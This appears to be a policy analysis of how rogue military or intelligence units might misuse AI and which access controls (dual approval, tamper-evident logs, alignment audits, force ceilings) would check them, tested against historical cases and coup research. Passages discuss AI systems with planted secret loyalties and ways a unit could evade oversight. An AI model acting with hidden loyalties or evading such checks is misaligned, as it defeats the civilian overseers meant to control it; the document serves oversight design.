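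In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The Pentagon's office has kept some independence and can still criticise the secretary in public. In December 2025 it reported that Hegseth had broken department rules by sending details of planned air strikes in Yemen from his personal phone. However, Hegseth had declined an interview, and the investigators had to rely partly on messages that a magazine had published, because the messaging app had deleted the originals.

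Complaints from inside the armed forces may also become rarer. Hegseth told senior officers in September 2025 that he was overhauling the inspector general system and would end anonymous complaints. Some of his reasons were fair, since unfounded complaints can stall an officer's career for a year or more. But a junior member of a secret unit takes a large risk by complaining, and might not do it if they have to give their name. Sergeant Franks signed his letter about Lavelle's false reports, but few people in his position wrote anything.

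Oversight of intelligence has also weakened. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. Trump removed its three Democrats in January 2025, which left it with one member and unable to open new investigations. The separate Intelligence Oversight Board receives agencies' own reports of possibly unlawful activity and advises the president, so it is well placed to tell a president what an agency has done without permission if the agency reports it. The congressional intelligence committees keep their legal powers, and for a highly secret AI programme they may be the only overseers outside the executive branch.

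### Britain and the European Union

Britain has no statute on military AI. The Ministry of Defence's rules, issued in November 2024 as *Dependable AI in Defence*, require each defence organisation to name a senior officer responsible for AI, which resembles the American reliance on commanders. Intelligence work is under tighter control. For the most intrusive surveillance, an agency needs a warrant signed by a minister and approved by a senior judge, an arrangement known as the double lock. An official who wanted to bypass the minister would have to bypass the judge too, and a commissioner's inspectors can examine the agency's records afterwards. The double lock applies to collecting data, but much less to what an AI system later does with it.

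Parliament's oversight has the same weakness as Congress's. The chair of its Intelligence and Security Committee warned in 2025 that the committee had too few staff to do its job, and its staff worked within the Cabinet Office, part of the government it was supposed to watch.

The European Union has the most extensive AI law of the three, but the AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes or runs them, because the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. If an army lends such a system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. National law governs what defence ministries and intelligence services do with AI internally, and it varies a great deal among the 27 countries. To find out what a unit is doing with AI, a French or Polish minister has to rely on much the same inspectors,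 committees and courts as before the Act.

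## What limits on access have been proposed, and would they have stopped past cases?

An access control is a technical or legal rule about who may use an AI system, for what purpose, with whose approval, and what record is kept of the use. Researchers have proposed several, some of which borrow from the rules for nuclear weapons. American crews guard and maintain those weapons but mostly can't fire them without a code from higher command.

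### The nuclear precedent

American policy is that a nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never detonate otherwise. Insiders call this the "always/never rule", according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*.

The two-person rule requires at least two vetted people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Each must understand the task well enough to notice if the other takes a wrong or unauthorised step. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104* (2013) describes the rule's purpose as preventing a lone individual from taking such a step. The rule does little against two people who agree to break it, or against a whole crew that follows a rogue commander.

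Permissive action links guard against a rogue crew better than the two-person rule does, because they take part of the ability to launch away from the unit instead of dividing it among several people. They are coded locks that keep a weapon from arming or launching until someone enters the right code. Crews of land-based missiles, missile submarines and strategic bombers also need a code from outside, which they receive only after the president has authorised an attack. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) points out that the authority to use nuclear weapons is held much higher in the chain of command than the ability to launch them.

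John F. Kennedy decided in June 1962 to buy such locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) covered weapons held for American forces as well as for allied ones. A declassified paper in the file on *NSAM 160* lists possible aims in rising order of technical difficulty. It ranks preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces at a time of high tension or combat as harder than stopping a single psychotic individual. Officials were therefore considering disobedient units from the start.

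The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes the locks on nuclear weapons as a way to delay deliberate unauthorised use, not to make it impossible. The delay is useful because it gives other forces time to recover the weapon.

### Why AI is harder to lock

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons to doubt the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. First, most of AI's many uses have nothing to do with weapons. Second, AI has no equivalent of the plutonium or enriched uranium that a bomb needs and few can obtain. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have moved them in large numbers, and anyone who has a trained model can copy it. Third, even one old bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, so there is no obvious point at which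 to begin controls.

These are good arguments against trying to stop AI from spreading between countries, but they are weaker when applied to one country's armed forces. A defence ministry can decide what runs on its classified networks and who has an account, even though it can't stop the rest of the world from copying a model.

Copying still matters if a unit can run a downloaded model on its own machines. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft rules to help AI companies protect their models from the most capable foreign spies. The models would run at sites with no connection to outside networks, and hardware would limit how much data could leave, so that a thief could not get a whole model out even if every other defence failed. That would protect a company's best model, but a unit that wanted to avoid its minister's oversight could make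 do with one that is free to download.

AI is hard to restrict partly because it can be copied, but more because it is used constantly. A lock on a bomb blocks one act that crews almost never have a reason to perform. Staff officers may give AI agents thousands of instructions a day, and a request to charter an aircraft looks the same whether or not a minister has approved the operation. Controls on AI therefore have to require advance approval for a few dangerous uses and rely on records for the rest.

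### Permissions and approvals

Most of the proposals address AI companies. To adapt them, a defence ministry would have to decide who requests, approves, records and reviews each use, which the proposals often don't specify.

Role-based permissions are the most familiar control. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies set tiers of access to their most advanced internal systems, based on what each employee needs and possibly on security clearance. One team would enforce the rules through technical monitoring and human review, and a board would oversee deployment decisions. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of sensitivity, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each higher level.

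Permissions can also restrict the AI system itself. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (2026) argues for giving a system only the access that its mission needs. In one example, a system connected to unclassified, secret and top secret networks helps process handwritten notes in which some lines have no classification mark. If the system is allowed to mark those lines, it could label a secret as unclassified, and if it is allowed to use them in summaries, it could disclose a secret. The paper proposes removing both permissions so that those lines go to a person.

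In a ministry, an officer would request permission for a particular task, and an official outside the unit would grant it for a limited time. The software would record the grant, and an inspector would regularly review the list and cancel permissions that nobody needed. A supply officer's AI agents could then schedule deliveries but not approve payments. The inspector would have to review the permissions together, because permissions that are safe individually can fail in combination, according to a formal analysis in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026).

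Dual approval requires a second person to approve the most dangerous uses. Forethought suggests that access to models without guardrails (trained refusals and monitoring) could require permission from several people. It also suggests that AI systems might refuse to help with research that could give AI systems secret loyalties until several people approve, with more approvals required for projects that use more computing power. Thiergart and colleagues build on an American government standard under which a system carries out certain commands only after two authorised people approve. Each approver can hold part of a cryptographic key, so that neither can act alone. The standard advises organisations to consider rotating approvers, because two people who always work together may start to collude.

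For a military unit, the second approver should be a civilian outside the chain of command. An officer would state the purpose of the request, the commander and the civilian would each decide whether to approve it, and a record of the request and both decisions would go to an inspector. A second approval from inside the organisation adds little. In COINTELPRO, FBI headquarters was already approving the field offices' operations.

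The civilian also has to understand the request, as the nuclear rule requires of both people present, and have time to read it. Suppose a headquarters' agents take 100,000 actions a day and each approval takes five minutes. If one action in a thousand needs approval, one official could handle the day's requests in about eight hours. If one in a hundred needs it, each day's requests would take about 83 hours, and officials would soon approve them without reading them.

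### Logs and audits

Forethought recommends that AI projects log how people use their systems and review the logs afterwards, together with information about each user's duties. Reviewing many sessions together may reveal a suspicious pattern that isn't visible in any single session. Forethought also wants information about high-stakes uses, such as military ones, to reach officials, expert bodies and legislators from all major parties.

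In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a short digital fingerprint calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry means the fingerprints after it no longer match. If an inspector receives the latest fingerprint every day, the unit can't change old entries without being detected, though it could still use a system that keeps no log. The software would write entries automatically, without anyone approving them. Inspectors would read the entries, and legislators with clearance could ask for any part of the log.

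Inspectors wouldn't have to read everything. Suppose that they read a random 2 per cent of entries and would recognise an incriminating one if they saw it. If an operation leaves n such entries, the chance that they see at least one is

1 − 0.98^n

An operation that leaves 10 entries has an 18 per cent chance of discovery, and one that leaves 100 has an 87 per cent chance. The chance reaches 42 per cent at 27 entries, and the unit in the earlier example obeyed when the chance was higher than that. Small operations could therefore escape a random sample, but an operation that used AI agents for most of its work would probably leave far more than 27 entries. These figures also assume that inspectors would recognise what they read, which is harder to justify.

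Outside auditors examine the system as well as its use. Forethought proposes alignment audits, in which independent auditors would search a model for hidden objectives, with access to its internal workings, its training data and preferably the code and records from its development. A separate team would try to get unauthorised access or plant a secret loyalty, to test whether the defences worked together. The Pentagon tests its nuclear security similarly, in exercises where one force attacks and another defends. In a ministry, an inspector general or a legislative committee would request the audit and choose the auditor, and the agency could not veto it. The auditor would record the findings, and the committee would check whether the agency had fixed the problems.

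Congress has considered a weaker limit. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Foushee, 2026), proposed in June by a House member from North Carolina, would require the defense secretary to review the risks of the Pentagon's advanced AI, report to Congress within 180 days and then publish an unclassified summary. It would also ban spending on any advanced system the secretary finds to pose "an unacceptable risk to human control". The threshold for "advanced" is low enough to cover practically every large model in use, since OpenAI's GPT-3 passed it in 2020. In October, Allison McManus also asked Congress for guardrails on military AI in the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

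Foushee's text would give Congress regular information, but it has two gaps in guarding against rogue units. The department would be reviewing itself, and several of the bans apply only to things an AI system does "without human authorization", such as copying itself or acquiring large amounts of computing power. A colonel's approval would count as human authorization even if no civilian knew about it.

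### Limits on force, suppliers and purchases

Forethought proposes that no single person should control enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup, and describes two ways to prevent it. Junior officers could each command a small group of weapons, so that a general would need their cooperation. Or large groups of weapons could act together, but only on orders that several people had approved, with more approvals required for bigger changes to the weapons' objectives and perhaps a court able to veto unlawful orders. Forethought also recommends that each weapon have a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI behaving well. More speculatively, it suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens at home.

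The proposal gives no number for the ceiling on how much of an automated force one commander may control. As a rough guide, Davidson suggests that 10 per cent of the force might be enough for a coup. With a ceiling of 2 per cent, a commander plotting a coup would need four others, any of whom might refuse or report the plan. The weapons' own software would enforce and record the limit. A commander who wanted to exceed it would apply to the defence minister, and a legislative committee would review every exception.

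Using several suppliers protects mainly against secret loyalties, because tampering by one supplier would not affect the others' weapons. Forethought adds that this protection fails if the manufacturers all rely on AI from the same developer, so the models used to design and operate the weapons must also vary. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) favours replaceable models because one supplier's policies, updates or withdrawal could narrow a military's choices. Under this limit, a command would request a system, a civilian purchasing office would check that no supplier's share was too large, and a central register would show which model ran where. Auditors could then test whether the force still worked with one supplier's models switched off.

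The last proposal is for governments to buy only law-following AI, as O'Keefe and colleagues recommend for sensitive roles. Forethought lists this first among its candidate rules. An agency would request a model, independent testers would check whether it followed the law, and purchasing officials could approve the contract only if it passed. The test results would stay on file, and the testers would repeat the tests after every major update.

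The government has strong influence over AI suppliers through its purchasing. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) points out that federal contracts can impose duties that the June 2026 executive order on AI leaves voluntary. The Trump administration has been using that influence to loosen limits instead. Jacobin's *Trump's Latest AI Contract Clause Scraps Crucial Safeguards* (2026) reported on a draft clause that would require suppliers to make AI available to every federal agency "for any lawful government purpose", even for uses that the systems are designed to prevent. A model built to follow the law might still comply with this clause, but a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, which supports such models, concedes that the law will always have gaps.

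### The six cases again

Past cases offer a rough test of these controls. The table assumes that AI agents did the office work in each of the six operations, that autonomous weapons did the fighting at Mukden, Algiers and in Vietnam, and that each control worked as intended, with a second approver from outside the agency. It compares each operation under one control with the same operation under none. "Stopped" means that the control would probably have prevented all or most of the operation, and "sooner" means that civilians or the public would probably have learned of it earlier. The entries are the author's judgment, not findings from any of the proposals.

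| Control | Mukden | Algiers | COINTELPRO | Lavelle | Iran-Contra | CIA search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-based permissions | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference | Stopped |
| Dual approval | Stopped | Stopped | Sooner | Stopped | No difference | Stopped |
| Tamper-evident logs | No difference | No difference | Sooner | Sooner | Sooner | Sooner |
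| Ceiling on autonomous force | No difference | Stopped | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Several suppliers | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Outside audits | No difference | No difference | Sooner | No difference | Sooner | No difference |
| Law-following AI | No difference | Stopped | Sooner | Sooner | Sooner | No difference |

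Role-based permissions would not have stopped five of the cases, because the work was part of someone's job or the organisers could find help elsewhere. Lavelle was supposed to plan air strikes, and FBI agents were supposed to watch suspected subversives. The retired generals at Algiers commanded no troops, but serving officers joined them. The exception is the CIA's search, because the Senate committee could have controlled the permissions for its own part of the network.

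Of the proposed limits, dual approval does best against the past cases. At Mukden in 1931, the cabinet had to act to stop the army, and it was too weak to do so. If the army's forces had been autonomous and had needed a code from Tokyo to advance, the army would have had to get the cabinet to release it, and hesitation in Tokyo would have stopped the conquest. This is still the least certain entry in the table, because the faked Chinese attack might have justified the first night's fighting as self-defence, and a cabinet that agreed within days to pay for unauthorised troops might have released the code as quickly.

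If Lavelle had needed a civilian's approval before each strike on North Vietnam, the strike would have gone ahead with that approval on record or not at all. The disputed missions were a tiny share of his command's flights, so a rule that covered only strikes on the North would have been workable. In COINTELPRO, an approver at the Justice Department would have seen what the FBI was really doing, but some attorneys general wanted political intelligence and might have approved it.

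Logs would have helped in all four American cases, though in the CIA case they would have given only days or weeks of extra warning, since the director told senators within the month. They would not have helped at Algiers, where events were public, or at Mukden, where a consul warned Tokyo almost at once, because information is no use to a government that won't act on it. Audits are slower than logs, so they help only with operations that last for years.

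A ceiling on force would have mattered only at Algiers, where the generals would have needed other commanders to release their weapons, and many commanders were waiting to see who would win. At Mukden, other officers in the Kwantung Army would probably have released theirs, because they either shared the plan or believed that the Chinese had attacked. Law-following AI would also have failed at Mukden, because the orders looked like self-defence. It might not have stopped the CIA's search either, because lawyers had approved the search and the agency had an arguable claim to the network.

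None of the six cases depended on a disloyal supplier, so the row for several suppliers is empty. That control can still be useful, because it guards against a danger that did not exist in 1931 or 1986. No control would have stopped Iran-Contra, because its organisers had already moved their money and aircraft outside the government and could have moved their AI there too. The logs would have covered only what North and Poindexter did on White House computers, although in 1986 records of that activity gave investigators much of their evidence.

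The table overstates how well the controls would have worked, because it treats them as effective and leaves out how the organisers might have adapted. The FBI already had a "do not file" procedure, so it would surely have looked for a way around better record-keeping.

### Delay, emergencies and secrecy

Soldiers can object that a second signature takes time they do not have. The government standard that Thiergart and colleagues use likewise tells organisations to weigh the risk of dual approval where public safety needs an immediate response. Nuclear forces show that delay is sometimes acceptable. The 1996 manual requires the same positive control of nuclear weapons in war as in peace.

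But nuclear forces aren't a typical case. War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake* argues that no command system can reconcile the flexibility that war requires with the tight control that prevents unauthorised launches. It recommends planning for fewer limited nuclear strikes, but that doesn't help with AI that an army uses all day. A better approach is to require approval only for uses that are both rare and dangerous, such as launching a cyber operation or removing a model's guardrails. Civilians should authorise whole categories of defensive action in advance, so that an air defence battery doesn't have to wait for approval before shooting at an incoming missile.

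Any such system needs an exception for emergencies, and exceptions tend to last. American presidents have renewed the national emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year for more than four decades, so requiring renewal is a weak safeguard by itself. The Air Force's exception to the two-person rule is a better model because it is narrow, covering an immediate threat to people's safety or to the security of the weapon. The instruction explicitly excludes war plan exercises.

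For AI, an emergency exception to the controls could expire after a few hours unless an official outside the unit confirmed the emergency, and the log could keep running throughout. Outside confirmation matters most because without it a unit could suspend the controls just by reporting an attack, as the Kwantung Army could have done after its small explosion beside a railway.

Governments put their most sensitive work in secret compartments, programmes that only named people may know about. These are harder to oversee because an inspector can't ask for the log of a programme they have never heard of. American law also lets the defense secretary limit reports on some of these programmes to a few leaders of congressional committees. One remedy is to require every programme to keep a log, however secret, and let secrecy restrict only who may read it. A small cleared staff could hold a complete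 list of compartments that use advanced AI and compare it with bills for computing power and suppliers' delivery records. Any programme that appeared in the bills but not on the list would need explaining. This check would not catch a small office running a downloaded model on a few ordinary computers.

Even full access is of little use to overseers who can't interpret what they see. Forethought recommends building technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature, and having people review sensitive uses with the help of AI. The reviewers would need a model that the agency had not chosen or altered, and someone able to tell when it was wrong. The Pentagon has instead made recent cuts to its testing office and has vacancies in its responsible-AI office. Until that changes, the most dependable controls are those that need the least expertise, such as an automatic expiry date or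 a second key in another building.

### Who holds the key?

The most serious objection to controlling access centrally is that it strengthens whoever is in control. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. Their locks stop a crew from acting without the president, but don't stop the president from acting alone. Brookings' *An Overview of the Nuclear Command and Control System* (2020) confirms that the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons, though past presidents have occasionally delegated the authority. Wellerstein (2020) finds that one leader appears to hold this power in nearly every nuclear-armed state. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) argues that the American system was designed to remove obstacles to a president's launch order, not to create deliberation.

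A government that copied this arrangement for AI would greatly weaken rogue colonels while greatly strengthening its own leader. Splitting control among several people is an alternative, but it also creates new powers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likens multiparty control of AI to permissive action links, and warns that those with a veto could gain enormous power. Forethought sees a similar danger in training AI systems to defer completely to a committee that interprets their rules, since the committee could then use the systems to stage a coup.

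Control over access is already becoming more centralised and less public. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence research institute RUSI, the American government was to get an exclusive early preview of the strongest models under the June 2026 executive order, with a classified threshold for which models were covered. An export control directive on AI followed ten days later. RUSI thinks these measures show that decisions about access are moving from open politics to national security. Leicht similarly writes in *Locked Down* that American officials are considering moving control over AI policy from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies.

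If an intelligence agency decided who could use the strongest models, it could give its own offices access, refuse it to inspectors, and cite security for both decisions. Intelligence agencies are among the bodies that civilians most need to watch, so this would be worse for civilian control than having no central gatekeeper.

The objection is a reason to divide the powers over access rather than abandon controls. One body could request a dangerous use, a second could block it, and a third could read the record. A civilian official who can only refuse is less dangerous than one who can also give orders, but someone else should be able to overrule a refusal openly, as with refusals by an AI system. In line with this approach, Forethought also suggests not merging AI development into a single national project unless other risks require it, and having legislators and courts oversee any such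 project.

Logs are the easiest control to share among several overseers, because many people can read the same record without gaining the power to use the system. Dual approval would have stopped more of the past operations, but it depends much more than logging does on who gives the second approval. If that official works for the commander, the approval adds little protection. If the head of government can dismiss the official at will, dual approval still protects the government from its own military officers, but it doesn't protect the legislature from the government.

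## Where is the danger greatest, and how does it compare with abuse by leaders themselves?

Rules that restrain officers usually give more power to the leaders above them. Whether a country benefits depends on whether its officers or its leaders are more likely to misuse AI. That differs between a rich democracy, a poor country with a history of coups and a one-party state.

### How often coups happen

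Powell and Thyne keep a list of successful and failed coup attempts since 1950. *Coups in Africa*, from VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, breaks the list down by region as of October 2023.

| Region | Attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 220 | 109 |
| Latin America | 146 | 70 |
| East Asia | 49 | 27 |
| Middle East | 44 | 21 |
| Europe | 17 | 8 |
| South Asia | 16 | 10 |
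| World | 492 | 245 |

The total is a little higher now. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) put it at more than 490 in July. Powell and Thyne then provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August, and warned that they would soon revise their data substantially. If the world had 160 independent states in an average year, there were about 12,000 country-years up to 2023, which gives a rough rate of one attempt every 24 country-years.

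Few countries are close to that average. Powell told VOA that coups have become increasingly limited to the poorest countries. Londregan and Poole (1990), in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, found a strong link between income and coups in 121 countries between 1950 and 1982. According to The Globalist, one classic study found that each doubling of income per head cuts the probability of a successful military coup by 40 to 70 per cent, depending on the region. After five doublings, a country would be 32 times as rich and have about 0.2 to 8 per cent of its original risk.

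Among twenty countries that have been rich democracies for the past fifty years, such as the United States, Britain, France and Japan, none has had a successful coup in that time. This record of 1,000 country-years is reassuring but not conclusive. If each country had a 0.3 per cent chance of a successful coup each year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none over that period, even though the group would average one roughly every seventeen years. The true risk is probably far lower, since the armed forces of these countries have hardly ever attempted a coup.

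The count also depends on what scholars include. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026, including 281 conspiracies that never became attempts. But no list of coups includes the breaches that matter more in settled democracies. Of the six past cases, only the revolt at Algiers resembles a coup, and COINTELPRO and Iran-Contra do not count towards the American total. Nobody has a comparable list of unauthorised operations, because many are still secret. Coup statistics are therefore a poor guide to where such operations are common. They may even mislead, because the countries with the fewest coups tend to have the largest intelligence services and the most advanced AI.

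### Why a strong enemy can keep an army loyal

An army that can protect a government can also overthrow it, an old problem that scholars call the guardianship dilemma. In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) used a simple mathematical model to test whether governments that need a strong army against a dangerous enemy run the greatest risk of a coup, and concluded that they do not.

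The model has two players, a ruler and a general. The ruler first chooses how competent a general to appoint, which social group he comes from and how many resources to give his army. The general then decides whether to stay loyal or attempt a coup. Afterwards, whoever is in power has to survive a threat from outside the government, which can be a foreign army or a domestic rebellion.

Let ruling the country be worth 1 to the general, and let b be what he gets under the present ruler. Let S be the chance that his coup succeeds, P the chance that his army defeats the outside threat, and c what the coup costs him. If he stays loyal, he can expect P × b. If he attempts a coup, he has to win twice, so he can expect P × S − c. He therefore attempts one when

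P × (S − b) > c

A more serious threat lowers P, which shrinks the left-hand side, while what the general stands to lose, on the right, stays the same. He would be risking his life for a prize that the enemy may soon take from him.

McMahon and Slantchev set b at 0.25 and c at 0.30 in their graphs. In their model, each side's chance of winning is its share of the combined strength. If the army has a strength of 4, counting both its resources and its general's competence, and the ruler's own guards have a strength of 1, a coup has a 4/5 chance of succeeding.

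| | Small threat (strength 1) | Large threat (strength 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of defeating the threat | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| General's expected gain from loyalty | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| General's expected gain from a coup | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| What he does | Attempts a coup | Stays loyal |

If the ruler knows how serious the threat is, she can always prevent a coup. She appoints the most competent general she can find, preferably from a group that does well under her rule, and gives him too few resources to tempt him. This sometimes leaves the army too weak for its enemy. But if the general knows more about the threat than she does, she risks building an army of the wrong size. If she builds the army best suited to a large threat and the threat turns out to be small, the general realises it before she does and attempts a coup. If she builds a smaller army to avoid a coup, a large threat may destroy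 them both. In this account, coups result from uncertainty about the enemy rather than from the enemy's strength.

As evidence for the model, McMahon and Slantchev cite research finding fewer coups during wars and international crises, when a government and its generals can hardly disagree about whether they are in danger, though they acknowledge that other explanations also fit. The recent coups in West Africa fit the model badly. Powell told VOA that countries with insurgencies are disproportionately likely to have coups, and the officers who took power in Niger and Burkina Faso blamed their governments for failing to stop Islamist fighters. The model assumes that a general has the same chance against the enemy whether or not he seizes power. But an officer who thinks bad politicians are losing the war will expect a coup to improve his chances, so a grave threat gives him a reason to seize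 power.

McMahon and Slantchev did not consider AI, so what follows is inference. First, the general's private knowledge causes the trouble in their model, and an agency that controls the threat-assessment software would have more of it. Civilians who could run their own assessments on the same data would narrow the gap in knowledge. Second, autonomous weapons would leave a plotter with fewer people to persuade, which would probably make a coup easier and so lower c. If c fell from 0.30 to 0.20 in the example, the general's expected gain from a coup under the large threat would double to 0.20, and he would no longer stay loyal.

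Third, the model assumes that whatever strengthens an army against the enemy strengthens it equally against the ruler, though McMahon and Slantchev allow that submarines and fighter jets may be exceptions. Software could extend the exception to all kinds of weapons. A government could buy weapons that fight at the border on a general's order but move towards the capital only on the government's order. That would solve the ruler's problem almost completely, but it would also mean that no general could turn the force against her, however she used it.

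Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds that soldiers can be disloyal in a second way, by declining to defend the ruler against a popular uprising, as Egypt's army did when it let Hosni Mubarak fall in 2011. Paine argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly for this reason. Such armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little motive to save the old one. They become reliably loyal only when a radical movement threatens everyone in the ruling elite.

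Paine's theory is about dictatorships, and applying it to AI is again an inference. A machine has no career to protect under the next government. If autonomous systems that obeyed the ruler replaced the troops, most of the force could no longer stand aside, so the ruler could make it as competent as she liked. The few officers and technicians who ran the systems could still stand aside, so she would watch them closely.

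### Setting one force against another

Many rulers divide armed force among separate bodies, such as an army, a presidential guard and a militarised police, so that none can act alone. This is called counterbalancing. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) tested whether it works, using data on many countries' security forces and sixteen case studies. Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions*, an interview about her later book, describes a dataset covering 110 countries over fifty years, compiled from more than 2,200 sources, including government documents and coup participants' memoirs.

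De Bruin found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed, but no less frequent, where a ruler counterbalances the army with rival forces. Attempts are more likely in the year after a ruler creates a new force, presumably because the army fears losing money and influence and acts before the new force is ready. The threat of a coup may also lead to the new force, since a leader who suspects a plot has good reason to create one.

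Counterbalancing protects a government only if the fall in the success rate of coups outweighs any rise in attempts. Suppose a country has a 4 per cent chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, both close to the world averages. The government's yearly risk of losing power to a coup is then 2 per cent. If a new guard cut the success rate to 30 per cent, the yearly chance of an attempt could rise to about 6.7 per cent before the government was worse off. These effect sizes are invented, but the example shows that a leader who survives the dangerous first year could end up safer, and that a leader could also fall because of creating the guard.

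The new force can itself become the danger. Niger's presidential guard carried out the country's July 2023 coup. In Sudan, Omar al-Bashir built up a paramilitary force partly as a counterweight to the army. In April 2023, four years after his fall, that force attacked the army, and the fighting became a civil war. Powell and Thyne classify the attack as an attempted coup in their data.

For AI, how counterbalancing works matters more than how effective it is. De Bruin finds that counterbalancing defeats coups mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, and much less by making it hard for forces to coordinate. Soldiers in a rival force fight back because they expect to lose their jobs, privileges or lives if the plotters win.

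Autonomous weapons have no expectations, so two robot forces would presumably balance each other only if different people commanded them and those people had something to lose. Buying the weapons from different suppliers would guard against tampering but would not give the commanders a reason to oppose each other. Forces programmed to stand still during a constitutional dispute would not be a counterweight. A leader who announced his own autonomous guard would be creating the kind of new force that seems to provoke coup attempts. AI might shorten the period of danger if he could build the guard quickly, but only he would benefit.

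### Three kinds of state

In established democracies, coups are so rare that even a large proportional increase would leave the risk small. AI will probably change the risk of unauthorised operations more in these countries than elsewhere, though they will not necessarily have the most abuse. They have big, secretive agencies full of desk work that AI can do, and they are buying advanced AI fastest. Their courts, legislatures and newspapers are also the best at uncovering such operations afterwards.

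In coup-prone states, AI changes less about the seizure of power. A small force can already take a weak capital, and about half of coup attempts succeed without AI. An analysis from the LSE finds that declining electoral competition is associated with a higher risk of coups, especially in countries between full democracy and autocracy, where governments rig elections and ignore constitutions. Stronger courts were also associated with higher risk, possibly because ruling groups in these countries use the courts against their opponents. They could misuse a legal check on military AI in the same way.

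AI's bigger effect in these states may come after a coup. Juntas need officials, police and informers, and AI could do some of that work for officers who have little support in the civil service. Six of the seven African countries with recent takeovers in VOA's account had economies smaller than $22 billion in 2022, so they would have to import the most capable systems. A foreign supplier might keep some control over those systems.

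One-party states are the hardest to judge because they publish the least. China's army belongs to the Communist Party, not to the state. The party's Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, commands it, and political commissars serve alongside commanders down through the ranks. Mao Zedong's rule from 1938, that the party commands the gun, is still official doctrine. McMahon and Slantchev suggest in passing that size and complexity might explain why the Chinese, Soviet and North Korean armies have stayed out of politics, since a general would struggle to organise so many people in secret. The Soviet example is doubtful, because the defence minister and the head of the KGB joined a coup attempt in 1991. If size does protect the party, replacing soldiers with machines would weaken that protection.

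Xi Jinping does not seem to take his generals' loyalty for granted. In October 2025 the Communist Party expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and three months later the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the commission's most senior vice-chairman. Officially, these cases are about corruption and discipline, and outsiders can't tell how much they are about loyalty.

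A party in this position has reason to like machines, because they don't form factions, and reason to distrust any weapon that acts without human approval. China's public position does not show which reason matters more. At United Nations talks in 2018, China supported banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but defined them so narrowly that a weapon would qualify only if it could not be switched off. Almost nothing that an army would want to build fits that definition, especially if the army answers to a party that insists on control.

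Human refusal has also mattered in China, where an officer defied the party's leaders but did not stop them. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army into Beijing to enforce martial law. The army went in under other officers, and a court sentenced him to five years in prison. If the army had been made up of obedient machines, the leaders would not have needed to find other officers to command it.

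### Does AI mainly strengthen leaders?

Xu's case supports a rival view, that AI helps leaders against their own security forces more than it helps those forces against their leaders. Members of the security forces can refuse particular orders, and a leader who antagonises them too much risks a coup, or an uprising that they do nothing to stop. Automation would weaken both of these limits on leaders, and AI surveillance would let leaders watch the officers who remained.

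Money may have the same effect. Governments that live on oil revenue can neglect their citizens more easily than governments that need to tax them, and a government that lived on AI profits might be able to do the same. This would happen more slowly than a coup, and it could happen while elections were still taking place and without anyone disobeying an order.

South Korea offers the best recent evidence of how human soldiers can hinder an elected leader's plan. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which his opponents controlled. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) describes how a colonel in the Capital Defense Command refused three times to let the special forces' helicopters into Seoul's airspace because nobody had clearly explained their mission to him. His refusals delayed them by more than 40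 minutes. The commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade kept the live ammunition in his possession and told his troops to avoid contact with civilians.

Lawmakers voted to lift martial law about two and a half hours after the declaration, so 40 minutes was a large part of the time available. According to I-CONnect, a blog on constitutional law, soldiers and police carried out the illegal orders half-heartedly, and some actively resisted. The blog also reports that another South Korean president ignored a similar vote in 1952. Yoon withdrew the declaration within hours.

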